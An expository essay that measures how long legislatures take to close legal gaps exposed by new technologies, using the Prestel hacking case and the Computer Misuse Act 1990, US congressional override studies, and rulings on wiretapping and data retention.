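# How quickly legislatures have closed legal gaps exposed by new technologies

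## What counts as a legal gap, and how is the time to close it measured?

A legal gap exists when a new technology lets people do something earlier lawmakers did not foresee, and judges find that existing law either does not cover it or covers it in a way no legislature chose. A legislature can close the gap with a statute, leave it to a regulator, or do nothing, and a statute may come within days or after many years. Lawyers have complained since the first railways that law lags behind technology, but they have mostly relied on examples. Measuring the delay requires deciding when it begins, when it ends, and how to treat gaps that are still open.

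An English hacking case from the 1980s shows how much those decisions matter. Between October 1984 and January 1985, Stephen Gold and Robert Schifreen used home computers and other people's passwords to get into Prestel, an information service that British Telecom ran over the telephone network. They read information without permission, altered stored data and ran up charges on other customers' accounts, mainly to show off their skill. No statute made it an offence to break into a computer, so prosecutors charged the two men with forgery, and a jury convicted them on 24 April 1986.

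Forgery required a "false instrument", which the Forgery and Counterfeiting Act 1981 defined to include any disc, tape, sound track or other device holding information "recorded or stored by mechanical, electronic or other means". Parliament had therefore considered electronic storage only three years before the break-ins, but it had not considered how a computer checks a password. Prestel held the customer's number and password in a small area of memory, compared them with its files and wiped them. The prosecution argued that this area of memory was the false instrument while it held the stolen details.

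The Court of Appeal rejected the prosecution's argument on 17 July 1987, in *Regina v Gold and Schifreen*, and quashed the convictions. It held that information is not "recorded or stored" when a machine keeps it for a moment and then erases it. It also objected that the prosecution's theory treated the deceiving instrument and the deceived machine as the same thing. Lord Lane, the Lord Chief Justice, said the men had dishonestly gained access to a data bank by a trick, but "That is not a criminal offence." He said the legislature should decide whether to make it one. The House of Lords, then the country's highest court, dismissed the prosecution's appeal on 21 April 1988 in *Regina v Stephen William Gold, and Robert Jonathan Schifreen* (1988), on the single ground that "recorded" and "stored" imply keeping something for an appreciable time so that it can be retrieved later.

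Parliament took just over two years to legislate after the Lords ruled. Five days after the ruling, a minister told the Commons that the Home Secretary would wait for the Law Commission, the official body that proposes law reform in England and Wales (Hansard, 26 April 1988). The Commission published a working paper that October. In May 1989 the government still had no "considered view" on whether hacking should be a crime (Hansard, 2 May 1989), and a bill from the MP Emma Nicholson ran out of time. The Commission published its final report in October 1989. Michael Colvin, a backbench MP who had drawn a high place in the ballot for private members' bills, introduced a bill based on it on 20 December 1989. The *Computer Misuse Act 1990* received Royal Assent on 29 June 1990. It created three offences: unauthorised access to a computer, such access with intent to commit a further crime, and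 unauthorised modification of a computer's contents.

### Choosing the clock

How long did the repair take? The case has two plausible starting dates and two plausible finishing dates.

| Start | Finish | Days |
|---|---|---|
| House of Lords, 21 April 1988 | Royal Assent, 29 June 1990 | 799 |
| House of Lords, 21 April 1988 | In force, 29 August 1990 | 860 |
| Court of Appeal, 17 July 1987 | Royal Assent, 29 June 1990 | 1,078 |
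| Court of Appeal, 17 July 1987 | In force, 29 August 1990 | 1,139 |

The longest count exceeds the shortest by 43 per cent, and nobody has to get a fact wrong to produce either.

The main measure starts with the exposing ruling, the decision that makes the gap plain. This is the decision of the highest court to rule on the point before a statute passes, or a lower court's decision if nobody appeals. Here the exposing ruling came in April 1988, though there is a decent argument for starting in 1987. Lord Lane had already indicated that the matter was one for the legislature, and Hansard for 20 November 1987 shows an MP asking for a change to the forgery statute because of the Court of Appeal's decision. But four days earlier the House of Lords had agreed to hear the prosecution's appeal. The prosecutors might still have won until April 1988, and a legislature has some reason to wait for the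 final ruling. The convention favours legislatures because it leaves out time when the problem was already visible, which in this case was 279 days.

The main measure, time to fix, is the number of days from the ruling that exposed a gap to the enactment of a statute aimed at it. In Britain, enactment means Royal Assent. For Gold and Schifreen, the time to fix is 799 days. The count stops at enactment because that is the day the legislature finishes its own work, and it has a single date in almost every system. Commencement is less suitable because drafters choose the date for reasons such as giving the police and the public notice, and some statutes come into force piecemeal. However, a gap can stay open after enactment. Section 18 of the Computer Misuse Act 1990 delayed commencement by two months, so nobody could commit the new offences through anything done in July 1990.

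Dates taken from later accounts can be wrong. *Revision of the Computer Misuse Act* (2004), a report by a group of British parliamentarians called the All Party Internet Group, states that events moved "for legislative matters, extremely rapidly" after the Lords' ruling. The same passage wrongly credits the Lords with overturning convictions that the Court of Appeal had quashed nine months earlier. It also dates the bill's second reading, the first full debate on a bill, to 2 May 1990, when the debate took place on 9 February. An error of twelve weeks matters little in a total of 799 days, but it would make the figure for a gap that closed in a month useless.

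The total of 799 days includes 608 before Colvin introduced his bill and 191 that Parliament then took to pass it. The timing was partly luck. In the second-reading debate, in Hansard for 9 February 1990, the MP William Powell welcomed the bill but complained that the government had left it to the "arbitrary processes" of the ballot. He pointed out that the members who came top might have had other priorities, and that the measure might have missed that session and the next one too. Colvin replied that the Commission's report had come too late for the government's programme, and that a backbench bill had attracted support from all parties. A different draw could still have added a year or more, which is a good reason not to read much into any one time to fix.

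### Kinds of gap and kinds of ruling

*Recurring Dilemmas* (Bennett Moses, 2007) sorts the legal problems that follow technological change into four kinds. First, a technology may need special laws to ban, restrain or encourage it, as railways did. Second, people may be uncertain how an existing rule applies, such as whether software is a good or a service. Third, a rule may cover too little or too much for its purpose under the new conditions. US courts admitted business records without their author's testimony only if the record was the original or first permanent copy, which excluded printouts from computers that constantly overwrite their files, until many judges relaxed the rule. Fourth, a rule may become obsolete. Some American states let farmers recover for trampled crops only if they had put up a proper fence, which kept the range open for cattle until barbed wire made fencing cheap.

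The gap in Gold and Schifreen changed from the second kind to the third. The law was uncertain while a jury could convict and an appeal court could acquit on the same facts, and after the ruling of April 1988 it was certain but too narrow. Rulings that expose a gap typically have this effect, which makes them good starting points for measuring the time to close it. A complete absence of law reaches the courts less readily, since a litigant needs some existing rule to argue about. Bennett Moses also gives a reason for caring about response time in particular. Critics can blame whoever wrote an ordinary rule that works badly, but if technology has changed since the rule was written, they may accuse lawmakers of slowness without accusing them of any original mistake.

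The rulings themselves come in three sorts, and a legislature has a different job after each:

- The statute does not cover the conduct. This is the Prestel case, and the repair is usually a new offence or a wider definition.
- A regulator has acted on the new technology and the court finds that it lacked the power. The legislature has to decide whether to grant it.
- The old law does cover the conduct, and the result is one that the legislature never chose. The repair then takes something away from whoever benefited from the ruling.

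These correspond roughly to the three levels of uncertainty that Crootof and Ard (2021), in *Structuring Techlaw*, find in disputes over technology: whether existing law applies, which institution should decide, and whether the law still achieves its aims. Crootof and Ard use "gap" only for the first level, where it is unclear whether any existing law governs. The wider sense is more useful for measuring how quickly legislatures act, because lawmakers who dislike what an old statute does to a new technology face the same choice as lawmakers who find no statute at all.

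The third sort can give a misleading measure of the time taken. Bennett Moses recounts how a court in 1842, in *Farwell v. Boston & Worcester Railroad*, held that railway workers had accepted the risks of the job and so could not recover from their employer for injuries. The judge reasoned that workers were best placed to keep each other safe. Air brakes and automatic couplers later undid that reasoning, yet only 16,287 of the 94,787 new American freight cars in 1890 had train brakes. Congress required the equipment in 1893 and took the defence away from railways that did without it. There was no gap in 1842, because the safety devices did not yet exist, so counting 51 years from the ruling overstates how long the gap lasted. A ruling marks the start of a gap only if the mismatch already existed when the court ruled.

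Some gaps come to light without a court ruling. In December 1989 someone posted a disk labelled as an introduction to AIDS to more than 20,000 computer users. Once loaded, it told them to send money to a post office box in Panama and threatened to impair their machines' memory. Colvin told the Commons that circulating such a disk was not in itself an offence. An incident that exposes a gap without a ruling is a triggering event. Its date is a weak starting point for measuring the delay, because it takes a court to establish that the old law fails. In 1986, for example, a lawyer might well have told Parliament that forgery covered password theft, and a jury would have agreed.

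Some repairs don't need a statute. A regulator may make an agency fix by changing a regulation, issuing guidance or granting licences. Something similar happened in 1970, when the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which govern what each side in a lawsuit must hand over, were amended to mention computer data explicitly, without a statute passed for the purpose. An agency fix may solve the whole practical problem, but without a statute the gap remains an open case, because the agency can withdraw the fix and a court can strike it down. The time to fix an open case is known only to be longer than the time elapsed so far.

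### The pacing problem and its critics

To explain the gap his bill addressed, Colvin told the Commons that the law "simply has not kept pace with the rate of progress" and that his 1964 Oxford dictionary did not list "computer" as a noun. Scholars call this the pacing problem, the claim that technology changes faster than law can follow. In 2009 the writer Larry Downes proposed a general rule that technology changes exponentially and legal systems only incrementally. The Technology Liberation Front, a blog hostile to most technology regulation, lists three causes: inventions combine to produce further inventions, the public quickly comes to expect more of them, and governments have grown less able to adapt.

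David Collingridge's *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) describes a related dilemma. Early in a technology's life, "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". By the time the effects are visible, industries and habits have formed around the technology, and controlling it has become slow and expensive. Exposing rulings nearly always come late, because somebody must use the technology and somebody else must object before a judge can rule. Time to fix therefore leaves out a good part of the whole delay. Gold and Schifreen began their break-ins three and a half years before the Lords ruled and five years and eight months before the Act.

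Critics doubt that law and technology are in a race. In *CRISPR Democracy*, published in *Issues in Science and Technology*, Sheila Jasanoff, Benjamin Hurlbut and Krishanu Saha argue that science and technology "govern lives as surely as law does". On that view, law and technology order society together, and it is misleading to picture one chasing the other. Crootof and Ard add that most existing law applies to most new technologies most of the time. The inventor of a new device, for example, must still obey commercial law when selling it. They also quote the legal scholar Meg Leta Jones, who writes that those accepting the pacing problem "unnecessarily accept a degree of irrelevance", and the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, who in 1976 called the myth of technological inevitability "a powerful tranquilizer of the conscience". The charge is that "law lag" is partly an excuse, because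 if law can never keep up, no legislator is to blame for doing nothing.

The Prestel case mostly supports the critics. The Scottish Law Commission's *Computer Crime* (1987) is dated 22 June 1987, more than three weeks before even the Court of Appeal ruled, and Colvin drew on it. Congress had passed its first computer crime provisions in 1984, the year the Prestel break-ins began. The delay between 1988 and 1990 arose because ministers chose to wait for advice and then left the bill to the private members' ballot, not because computing was changing too fast for Parliament. The wait was not entirely idle, since about a hundred organisations and individuals sent the Commission their views and the Act followed its report closely.

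It is less clear that a shorter time would have been better, because time to fix measures only speed, and a quickly passed law can be a bad one. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, argues that general law copes with most new technology and that statutes written for a particular technology tend to do harm. The main example is the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986. Congress aimed it at sophisticated intruders, then widened it in 1996 to cover nearly every computer connected to the internet. Its ban on exceeding "authorized access" came to threaten employees who broke office computer rules. The Supreme Court narrowed the ban only in 2021, in the case of a police officer who had looked up a licence plate for private reasons. Britain's statute was prepared more slowly, over two years and with more consultation, but it also left the meaning of "unauthorised" unsettled, and the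 problem reached court sooner. The All Party Internet Group recounts a 1997 ruling that police officers had committed no offence when they used the Police National Computer to find out whose car was outside an ex-wife's house, because they had authority to use the system.

### Why open cases have to stay in

Suppose that five rulings each expose a gap. Legislatures have closed three of the gaps, after 200, 400 and 900 days, and the other two are still open 1,500 and 3,000 days after their rulings. A researcher who counts only the closed gaps finds a median (the middle value) of 400 days and an average of 500. Including the open gaps raises the median to 900 days, and it will stay there whatever happens to them, because both have already been open for longer than that. The average will be at least 1,200 days, but its exact value depends on when the open gaps close, and it can't be calculated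 if one never does. The median is therefore the better summary of a record like this one.

Statisticians call cases that are still open censored, and recent ones are harder to handle. Suppose the fourth ruling were 300 days old instead of 1,500. Its gap might take more or less time to close than the one that took 400 days. Leaving it out would discard the fact that it has lasted at least 300 days, and recording it as closed at 300 days would be false. The standard remedy, the Kaplan–Meier estimate, counts each case for as long as there is information about it. On day 200 one of five open gaps closes, so 80 per cent remain open. By day 400 the recent case has dropped out of the count, and one of the remaining three closes, which brings the share still open to 53 per cent. On day 900 one of the remaining two closes, and the share falls to 27 per cent. The median, the point at which the share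 still open first drops to half or below, is again 900 days. The calculation assumes that recent gaps will close at the same rate as older ones, which would be wrong if legislatures were speeding up or slowing down. With so few cases, a single closure also changes the estimate a lot.

No formula can account for open cases that nobody has recorded. Rulings followed by no legislation are easier to forget than those followed by a famous statute, which enter the textbooks. Even a careful collection therefore probably makes legislatures look somewhat faster than they are.

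That danger shapes the rule for including a case. The dispute must concern something that a new technology made possible or newly common, and a court or tribunal must have issued a dated ruling of one of the three sorts. If a statute followed, its text or the debates on it must show that lawmakers aimed it at the gap. They may have overridden the court's reading of the old law or, as with the Computer Misuse Act, left that reading alone and created new offences. A ruling that no statute followed qualifies on the same terms and is recorded as an open case. Episodes that began with a triggering event are used only for comparison. Preparation before the ruling does not disqualify a case, but it belongs in the case history, because a legislature that already has a report, as Britain's did from the Scottish commission, has a head start.

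## How often and how fast do legislatures answer courts in general?

Whether 799 days is a quick response to a court ruling depends on how long legislatures usually take and how often they respond at all. Almost all the systematic research is on the US Congress and the US Supreme Court, and it covers every subject from bankruptcy to prisoners' rights. Congress overrides only a few percent of Supreme Court decisions, typically four or five years after the ruling.

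### Finding the overrides

The fullest count is in Christiansen and Eskridge (2014), *Congressional Overrides of Supreme Court Statutory Interpretation Decisions, 1967–2011*. They treated a statute as an override if it rejected the Court's holding outright, would have changed the result of the same case, or left that result alone but changed the outcome of later cases. They excluded decisions based on the Constitution or on judge-made common law. Where several decisions applied the same rule, they counted only the leading one.

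Overrides are hard to find because Congress rarely labels them. Eskridge searched the committee reports that accompany federal statutes for references to Supreme Court decisions, and in 1991 listed 121 decisions that Congress overrode between 1967 and 1990. After that, committee reports discussed court decisions much less, so the new study added a second method. The two lawyers looked up every Supreme Court decision from the mid-1960s to 2010 on Westlaw, a legal database whose editors flag decisions that later statutes displaced, and read the statutes behind the flags. About half the flags did not point to a real override. Together the two methods found 286 overrides of 275 decisions.

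Christiansen and Eskridge's definition is narrower than the repair of a legal gap. In 1994, for example, the Court refused to let investors sue people who had aided and abetted securities fraud. The next year Congress empowered the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates the markets, to pursue such people itself. Christiansen and Eskridge did not count this, because Congress did not change the rule on private lawsuits. By the same reasoning, they would probably have left out the Computer Misuse Act.

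### How long Congress took

| Date of override | Overrides | Mean years since the decision | Median years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970s | 68 | 10.76 | 3.81 |
| 1980s | 75 | 10.50 | 4.44 |
| 1990s | 104 | 9.28 | 4.69 |
| 2000s | 28 | 20.93 | 7.84 |
| All, 1967–2011 | 286 | 11.39 | 4.64 |

The means are a poor guide because very old decisions inflate them. Congress overrode decisions from 1806 and 1889 in the Class Action Fairness Act of 2005, and without those two the average for the 2000s falls to about ten years. The overall median is 4.64 years, or about 1,700 days, more than twice as long as Parliament took after the Prestel ruling. The median rose in every decade, although 28 overrides are too few to show how much Congress had slowed by the 2000s.

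How quickly Congress acted depended a good deal on why it acted. In about two-thirds of overrides, it was updating policy and had no particular disagreement with the Court. In about a fifth, it was restoring what it took to be the original meaning of a statute that the Court had misread. These restorative overrides took 3.52 years on average, compared with 13.18 years for all other overrides. Christiansen and Eskridge think a ruling that angers an organised group gives the group's allies in Congress a reason to act at once, whereas modernising an old rule is not urgent.

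Some of the 286 are technology cases. In 1968 and again in 1974, the Court held that cable television companies did not infringe copyright under a 1909 statute when they relayed broadcast programmes. Congress changed both results in the Copyright Act of 1976, eight years after the first decision and two years after the second. Because the Act rewrote the whole of copyright law and overrode six decisions, the timing of the change had more to do with that larger revision than with either ruling.

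Congress often overrides several decisions in one statute. Only 120 of the 286 overrides came in statutes that overrode a single decision, and the other 166 came in 46 statutes. One of these, the Civil Rights Act of 1991, overrode twelve decisions on job discrimination, eight of them less than two and a half years old. A large bill that is bound to pass (a legislative vehicle) can therefore make the response to a recent ruling look very fast and the response to an old one look very slow.

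### How many decisions stand

In *The Influence of Congressional Preferences on Legislative Overrides of Supreme Court Decisions* (2014), Uribe, Spriggs and Hansford searched the published legislative histories of federal statutes for responses to all 5,484 Supreme Court decisions from 1946 to 1990, including constitutional ones. They found 197 overrides, or 3.6 per cent of the decisions, a rate that cannot be calculated from a list of overridden decisions alone.

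The true share of decisions overridden is probably higher. Congress had only months to respond to the 1990 decisions before the data end, and searches of legislative histories miss some overrides that Westlaw flags. But even if the rate were twice as high, more than 90% of the decisions would have stood.

The median of 4.64 years covers only decisions that Congress has overridden. Leaving out the others matters more here than in the earlier five-case example, because nearly all the decisions still stand. If every decision is included, the share still standing never falls close to half, so there is no median time to override. A forecast based on the 4.64-year figure therefore assumes that Congress will override the ruling at some point.

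However, 3.6 per cent is probably too low a starting point for rulings in which judges say openly that the law has failed to reach some harmful conduct. Most Supreme Court decisions leave nobody with much of a grievance, or leave one that Congress doesn't share. How much higher the starting point should be depends on what distinguishes overridden decisions from others.

### Which decisions Congress overrides

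Christiansen and Eskridge compared the decisions Congress overrode with several broader samples of Supreme Court decisions.

| Trait of the decision | Overridden decisions | Comparison sample |
|---|---|---|
| Close vote (five or six justices in the majority, or a plurality of four) | 49% | 40% |
| Unanimous vote | 28% | 35% |
| Federal government's view lost | about 50% | about 30% |
| Majority or concurring opinion explicitly invited Congress to act | about 20% | about 2% |
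| Court relied heavily on how the rest of the same statute was worded | over 40% | about 10% |

Overrides were also more common where the Court had read a regulatory statute narrowly, except in tax and intellectual property, where Congress more often narrowed a broad reading. Overridden decisions and those that were not overridden drew the same average number of briefs from outside groups, 3.5, after adjustment for the growth in such briefs over the decades.

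In 1978 the Supreme Court stopped work on a $100 million dam to protect a small fish, the snail darter, because the Endangered Species Act plainly required it. Both the majority and the dissent urged Congress to change the law, and that same year Congress created a procedure for exempting projects. The procedure did not save the dam, so Congress exempted it by name in a later appropriations act.

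The table shows how often overridden decisions had each trait, but a forecaster needs to know how often decisions with each trait are overridden. Combining the two studies gives a rough estimate. Suppose Congress overrides 36 of 1,000 decisions, the rate Uribe and colleagues found. About seven of those 36 would contain an explicit invitation to override, as would about 19 of the 964 that survive. Congress would then override seven of the 26 decisions with an invitation, or 27 per cent. The same calculation for decisions with a close vote gives a little over 4 per cent, barely above the base rate of 3.6 per cent. The 27 per cent is crude because the two studies cover different years and define overrides differently, but it suggests that Congress usually leaves a decision in place even when it contains an explicit invitation.

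Christiansen and Eskridge say they offer "only a strong set of correlations" and no causal account. For example, the median override came after 1.5 years when a dissenting justice strongly urged Congress to act, and after five years otherwise. Such dissents may prod legislators, or justices may write them about subjects already on the congressional agenda. The difference in average times also fell just short of statistical significance. None of these traits was chosen with technology in mind, and whether the correlations hold for technology cases needs separate checking.

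The frequency of overrides also varies by subject. Congress rarely overrode decisions on telecommunications or energy, although it legislates on both. Christiansen and Eskridge favor the explanation that strong agencies run these fields, win more often in court, and can soften a bad ruling by rewriting their own rules, which takes away the pressure for a statute. That may be less true in future, because in 2024 the Supreme Court abandoned *Chevron* deference, the doctrine under which judges had accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute.

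### Whether and when

The usual statistical model of waiting times assumes that every case will eventually close, but some court decisions are never overridden. *Explaining the incidence and timing of congressional responses* (Hettinger and Zorn, 2005) therefore estimates separately whether an override happens and, if so, when.

They found that features of the case affect whether Congress overrides a decision, while politics in Congress and on the Court matters most for when it does. Congress was more likely to override a decision that had a dissent or that rejected the federal government's reading. Ideological distance between Congress and the Court made no difference to the odds of an override. This suggests that a judgment gives forecasters clues about whether a statute will follow, but that the statute's timing depends more on who holds power afterwards.

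Uribe and colleagues reached a seemingly opposite result on ideology. They started from the fact that many people can block a US statute. The president can veto a bill, a third of either chamber can sustain the veto, and 41 of the 100 senators can keep a debate from ending. If a Court decision lies politically between the most extreme of these blockers, any change makes at least one of them worse off, so the decision stands. If it lies outside that range, they all prefer a change, and Uribe and colleagues expected a change to be more likely the farther outside the decision lies.

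For an otherwise average decision, the yearly chance of an override doubled from 0.018 per cent at the minimum distance to 0.036 per cent at two standard deviations above the mean. This held for constitutional decisions as well as statutory ones. Congress also passed overrides when the current Court looked likely to reject them. After the Court protected flag burning in 1989, Congress quickly made it a crime, and the Court struck that statute down in 1990.

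The conflict with Hettinger and Zorn may be smaller than it looks, because Uribe and colleagues estimated the chance of an override in each year. That estimate reflects both whether an override happens and when, so it would show an effect of ideology even if ideology mostly affected the timing.

In their model, the odds of an override fell by about a sixth with each year of a decision's age, at least in the early years. Part of the decline occurs because Congress deals early with the rulings that bother it most and leaves the rest. Whatever the cause, a gap that has stayed open for ten years is less likely to be closed than a new one.

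### How steep was the decline, and when did it start?

Overrides have become rarer, but scholars disagree about when the decline began. According to *Academic highlight*, Frost's 2014 account of the dispute, law professor Richard Hasen repeated Eskridge's search of committee reports and found that Congress overrode 2.8 decisions per two-year term between 2001 and 2012, down from an average of twelve between 1975 and 1990. Hasen dated the drop to the years just after 1991 and blamed the growing distance between the parties.

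Christiansen and Eskridge found nearly the reverse for the 1990s. They counted 86 decisions that Congress overrode between 1991 and 1999, more than twenty per two-year term, and called the period the "golden age" of overrides. Overrides declined after 1998, the year the House of Representatives impeached President Clinton.

Much of the disagreement was over what to count. Hasen and James Buatti replied that many of the extra overrides were inadvertent, because there was no evidence that Congress knew it was displacing a Supreme Court decision. In their view, only conscious overrides are evidence of how Congress and the Court deal with each other.

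In *The Conscious Congress* (2015), Christiansen, Eskridge and Thypin-Bermeo replied that a statute binds courts whether or not a committee report mentions the case it targets. They also pointed out that reports may not discuss even obvious targets. For example, Congress passed one statute under the heading "Reversal of Adams Fruit Company, Inc. v. Barrett", but the committee reports did not analyse that decision.

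They then applied the stricter test anyway, counting only overrides where a committee report had analysed the decision. They found 62 after the Civil Rights Act of 1991, compared with Hasen's original 35. Buatti and Hasen had meanwhile added 25 to their own list, bringing it to about 60, so the two sides nearly agree on the number when they use similar definitions. The strict count also averages almost thirteen overrides per term from 1993 to 1998, which supports the later date for the decline.

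Two counts of congressional overrides of Supreme Court decisions show a similar decline. Christiansen and Eskridge's figures fall by 73 per cent from the 1990s to the 2000s, and Hasen's by 77 per cent from 1975–90 to 2001–12. The fall looks steeper than it was, partly because Westlaw took almost six years on average to flag an override, so counts for the latest years were incomplete when the study appeared. Christiansen and Eskridge doubt that late additions will make up the difference. The Supreme Court also decides roughly half as many cases as it did in the early 1980s, which gives Congress less to override.

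The cause is less settled. Polarisation can't be the whole explanation, because both it and overrides rose through the 1990s. Christiansen and Eskridge first suspected that the impeachment had exhausted the judiciary committees, which handle most overrides, but the committees' output of bills did not fit that explanation. They settled on a change of agenda: after 2001 Congress spent more time on terrorism, taxes and health spending, where courts play little part, and less on revising the big statutes that courts interpret every year.

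The strict count is more useful for measuring responses to new technology because it shows that lawmakers had the ruling in mind. Christiansen and Eskridge's broad definition includes some doubtful cases. For example, it counts the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 as an override of the 1984 decision that allowed home video recording, though the act mainly restricted the breaking of digital locks.

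Neither count goes beyond 2012, but Christiansen and Eskridge proposed a test of whether the downturn would last. In *Vance v. Ball State University* (2013), the Court voted five to four to narrow protection against workplace harassment, and the dissent asked Congress to correct the decision. Christiansen and Eskridge wrote that if Congress failed to do so within the decade, this would support the view that the downturn was a long-term trend. Congress had not overridden the decision by the end of the decade.

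Congress had a mixed response to other rulings from those years. In April 2014 the Court limited what a victim of child sexual abuse could recover from each person who possessed images of it, and in June it let some employers refuse to pay for contraceptive cover. Members of Congress introduced bills to counter both decisions within months. The contraception bill failed, but Congress passed a version of the restitution bill in December 2018, a little over four and a half years after the ruling, which is almost exactly the old median.

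### Rulings from lower courts

Most technology gaps come to light below the Supreme Court, in the federal appeals courts. *Congressional responses to federal circuit court decisions* (Lindquist and Yalof, 2001) found that Congress also responds to these rulings, but "with limited frequency". Congress has good reasons to wait. An appeals court binds only the federal courts in its own region, so its ruling may leave the law unchanged elsewhere. Another appeals court may disagree, or the Supreme Court may settle the matter. The timings above come entirely from Supreme Court decisions, so they could be too short for appeals court rulings, where waiting is more reasonable, or too long for cases where a regulator suddenly loses its powers and asks Congress for help.

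### After the override

Passing a statute does not always change what courts do. *Communication Breakdown* (Widiss, 2020) describes a study by Widiss and Brian Broughman that tracked citations to three groups of Supreme Court decisions: those the Court later overruled, those Congress overrode, and a control group of similar decisions left undisturbed. They subtracted negative citations, such as a note that a decision was no longer good law, from positive and neutral ones. Because most overrides apply only to later events, they excluded the year of the change and the two years after it.

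Citations to overruled decisions dropped quickly. Citations to overridden decisions declined about as slowly as those in the control group, and most overridden decisions were still widely cited as controlling ten years later. The pattern held after the researchers accounted for how completely and explicitly each decision had been rejected. Citation counts cannot prove that any particular citation was a mistake, since a statute may displace only part of a decision. But Widiss also read rulings made under the ADA Amendments Act of 2008, in which Congress openly rejected the Supreme Court's narrow definition of disability, and found that courts regularly applied the old definition to events the new statute covered.

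Widiss blames poor information more than defiance. Legal databases generally mark a decision as overridden only once a later court says so, which takes more than four years on average. Christiansen and Eskridge found overrides using flags that work the same way, so their list probably lacks some that no court has noticed.

Time to fix does not include this delay, which is probably worst where a legislature amends an old definition and lawyers go on citing the old case. New offences, such as those in the Computer Misuse Act, should be less affected, because prosecutors must name the new provision to charge anyone.

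### What the US figures cannot say about parliaments

These studies cover only the US Congress, where there are unusually many ways to stop a bill. In a parliamentary system such as Britain's, ministers normally command a majority in the main chamber and control most of its timetable, and no president can veto bills. In Uribe and colleagues' model, fewer court decisions would then be protected from override, perhaps only those that match the governing party's preferences. Overrides could therefore be faster and more frequent, but the US data can't be used to estimate by how much.

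They also can't show what happens when the government itself is indifferent. In the United States, federal agencies took a visible part in about 70 per cent of the overrides that Christiansen and Eskridge studied, and got their way in three-quarters of those. Members of Congress can also take up a cause that the president ignores and take it through their own committees. A British backbencher has far fewer ways to do this. The Computer Misuse Act faced no veto or filibuster, but it still needed Michael Colvin's luck in the ballot for private members' bills to get started.

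## How fast did lawmakers respond to rulings on encryption and surveillance?

Lawmakers have responded to some surveillance rulings within two years. New laws followed rulings on bugging, phone records and email stored abroad after 184, 100 and 617 days respectively, compared with a median of about 1,700 days for the overrides of Supreme Court decisions that Christiansen and Eskridge counted. Other rulings in the same field have gone ten years or more without a statute.

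| Exposing ruling | Date | Statute | Time to fix (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Katz v. United States* | 18 December 1967 | US wiretap statute, 19 June 1968 | 184 |
| *Digital Rights Ireland*, in Britain | 8 April 2014 | DRIPA, 17 July 2014 | 100 |
| *Digital Rights Ireland*, in the EU | 8 April 2014 | None | Over 4,400 |
| Microsoft's Irish emails | 14 July 2016 | CLOUD Act, 23 March 2018 | 617 |
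| *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* | 6 May 1999 | None (agency fix after 253 days) | Over 10,000 |
| *United States v. Warshak* | 14 December 2010 | None | Over 5,800 |
| Apple's locked iPhone, Brooklyn | 29 February 2016 | None | Over 3,900 |

Three of the seven gaps closed, each in under two years. The other four are still open, so there is no median time to fix. Counts for the open cases run to 5 December 2026, except the EU's, which stops in July 2026. Seven selected cases can't give a reliable rate, but the pattern fits Uribe and colleagues' finding that an override becomes less likely the longer a decision stands.

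### Wiretapping after Katz

The FBI suspected Charles Katz of phoning bets from Los Angeles to Miami and Boston. Without a warrant, agents fixed a microphone to the outside of the public phone booth he used, and the recordings helped convict him. Since 1928 the Supreme Court had held that listening in was not a search if nobody trespassed. It abandoned that rule in *Katz v. United States* (1967) and extended the Fourth Amendment, the constitutional ban on unreasonable searches, to whatever people reasonably expect to keep private. The Court added that a judge could have approved this bug in advance.

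Congress had banned nearly all wiretapping in 1934, but according to the legal scholar Herman Schwartz, the Justice Department read the ban so narrowly that officers tapped widely and few people faced prosecution. After *Katz*, officers needed a warrant for something they did routinely, and no federal statute set out how to get one. Congress could not reverse the ruling, because it rested on the Constitution, so it could only write a procedure that the Court would accept. The Court had already indicated what that would require in *Berger v. New York*, on 12 June 1967, when it struck down a state eavesdropping law for having too few limits. Counting from *Berger*, the fix took 373 days.

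Police had long wanted to use wiretaps as evidence. Albanese (1980), in *Wiretapping and the Crime Control Ideology*, argues that the Justice Department manipulated public opinion during the 1960s to win support for allowing it. But by 1968 the Attorney General, Ramsey Clark, opposed wiretapping outside national security cases, and President Johnson criticised the wiretap provisions even while signing them. The push came from Congress, where Senator John McClellan had introduced a wiretapping bill in January 1967, before either ruling. The provisions became Title III of a large crime bill, and the House accepted the Senate's version on 6 June 1968, the day Robert Kennedy died after being shot. Because Congress already had a draft, a larger bill to carry it and a national shock, 184 days is a poor guide to how fast it can legislate from scratch. *Katz* is also a borderline technology case,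 since police had been tapping telephones for decades.

Title III, which lets judges authorise surveillance for listed crimes, is still in force, and Congress extended it to electronic communications in 1986. It left the president's national security powers alone, as Time noted in *The Law*, but in 1972 the Supreme Court held that domestic security wiretaps need a warrant too. In another part of the same Act, according to the civil liberties site Privacy SOS, Congress tried to get round the *Miranda* decision by allowing confessions from suspects whom police had not told of their rights. The Supreme Court rejected that attempt in 2000.

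### Two responses to one European ruling

From 2006, the EU's Data Retention Directive required phone and internet companies to keep records of who contacted whom, when and from where, though not what they said. The EU's Court of Justice annulled the directive on 8 April 2014 in *Digital Rights Ireland*. The judges found that keeping everyone's data indiscriminately was a disproportionate intrusion on privacy and data protection (González Vidal and Mildebrath, 2026, *Towards new EU data retention rules*).

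British ministers had implemented the directive through regulations in 2009, and the annulment put the legal basis of those regulations in doubt. The government replaced them under the *Data Retention and Investigatory Powers Act 2014* (DRIPA). The Act's explanatory notes give the ruling as the reason. The law firm Penningtons (2014) reported that ministers feared companies would start deleting the data.

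The government published the bill on 10 July, 93 days after the ruling. It passed all its Commons stages on 15 July and received Royal Assent on 17 July, three days after its introduction. *UK emergency legislation on data retention*, by the campaign group EDRi, reports that all three main parties backed the bill after secret negotiations. Campaigners objected that it kept the blanket retention the Court had condemned. Privacy International's *The history of DRIPA 2014* adds that governments had avoided asking Parliament for this power for nearly 15 years. The three-month wait before publication weakens the case for giving MPs only one day to consider the bill.

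Exactly a year after Royal Assent, the High Court ruled in favour of two of those MPs, David Davis and Tom Watson, and declared the Act's data retention section unlawful. Its main reasons were that the Act did not restrict access to the data to serious crime cases or require independent approval. The judges suspended their order until after 31 March 2016 to give Parliament time to respond, as the legal blog Panopticon reported in *DRIPA 2014 declared unlawful*. The government appealed, and in December 2016 the EU court again ruled against indiscriminate retention, ten days before DRIPA was due to expire. By then Parliament had passed the Investigatory Powers Act 2016. In 2018 the High Court ruled against that Act too, over access to retained data, and ministers amended it by regulation that October. The 100-day time to fix therefore covers only the first of several attempts.

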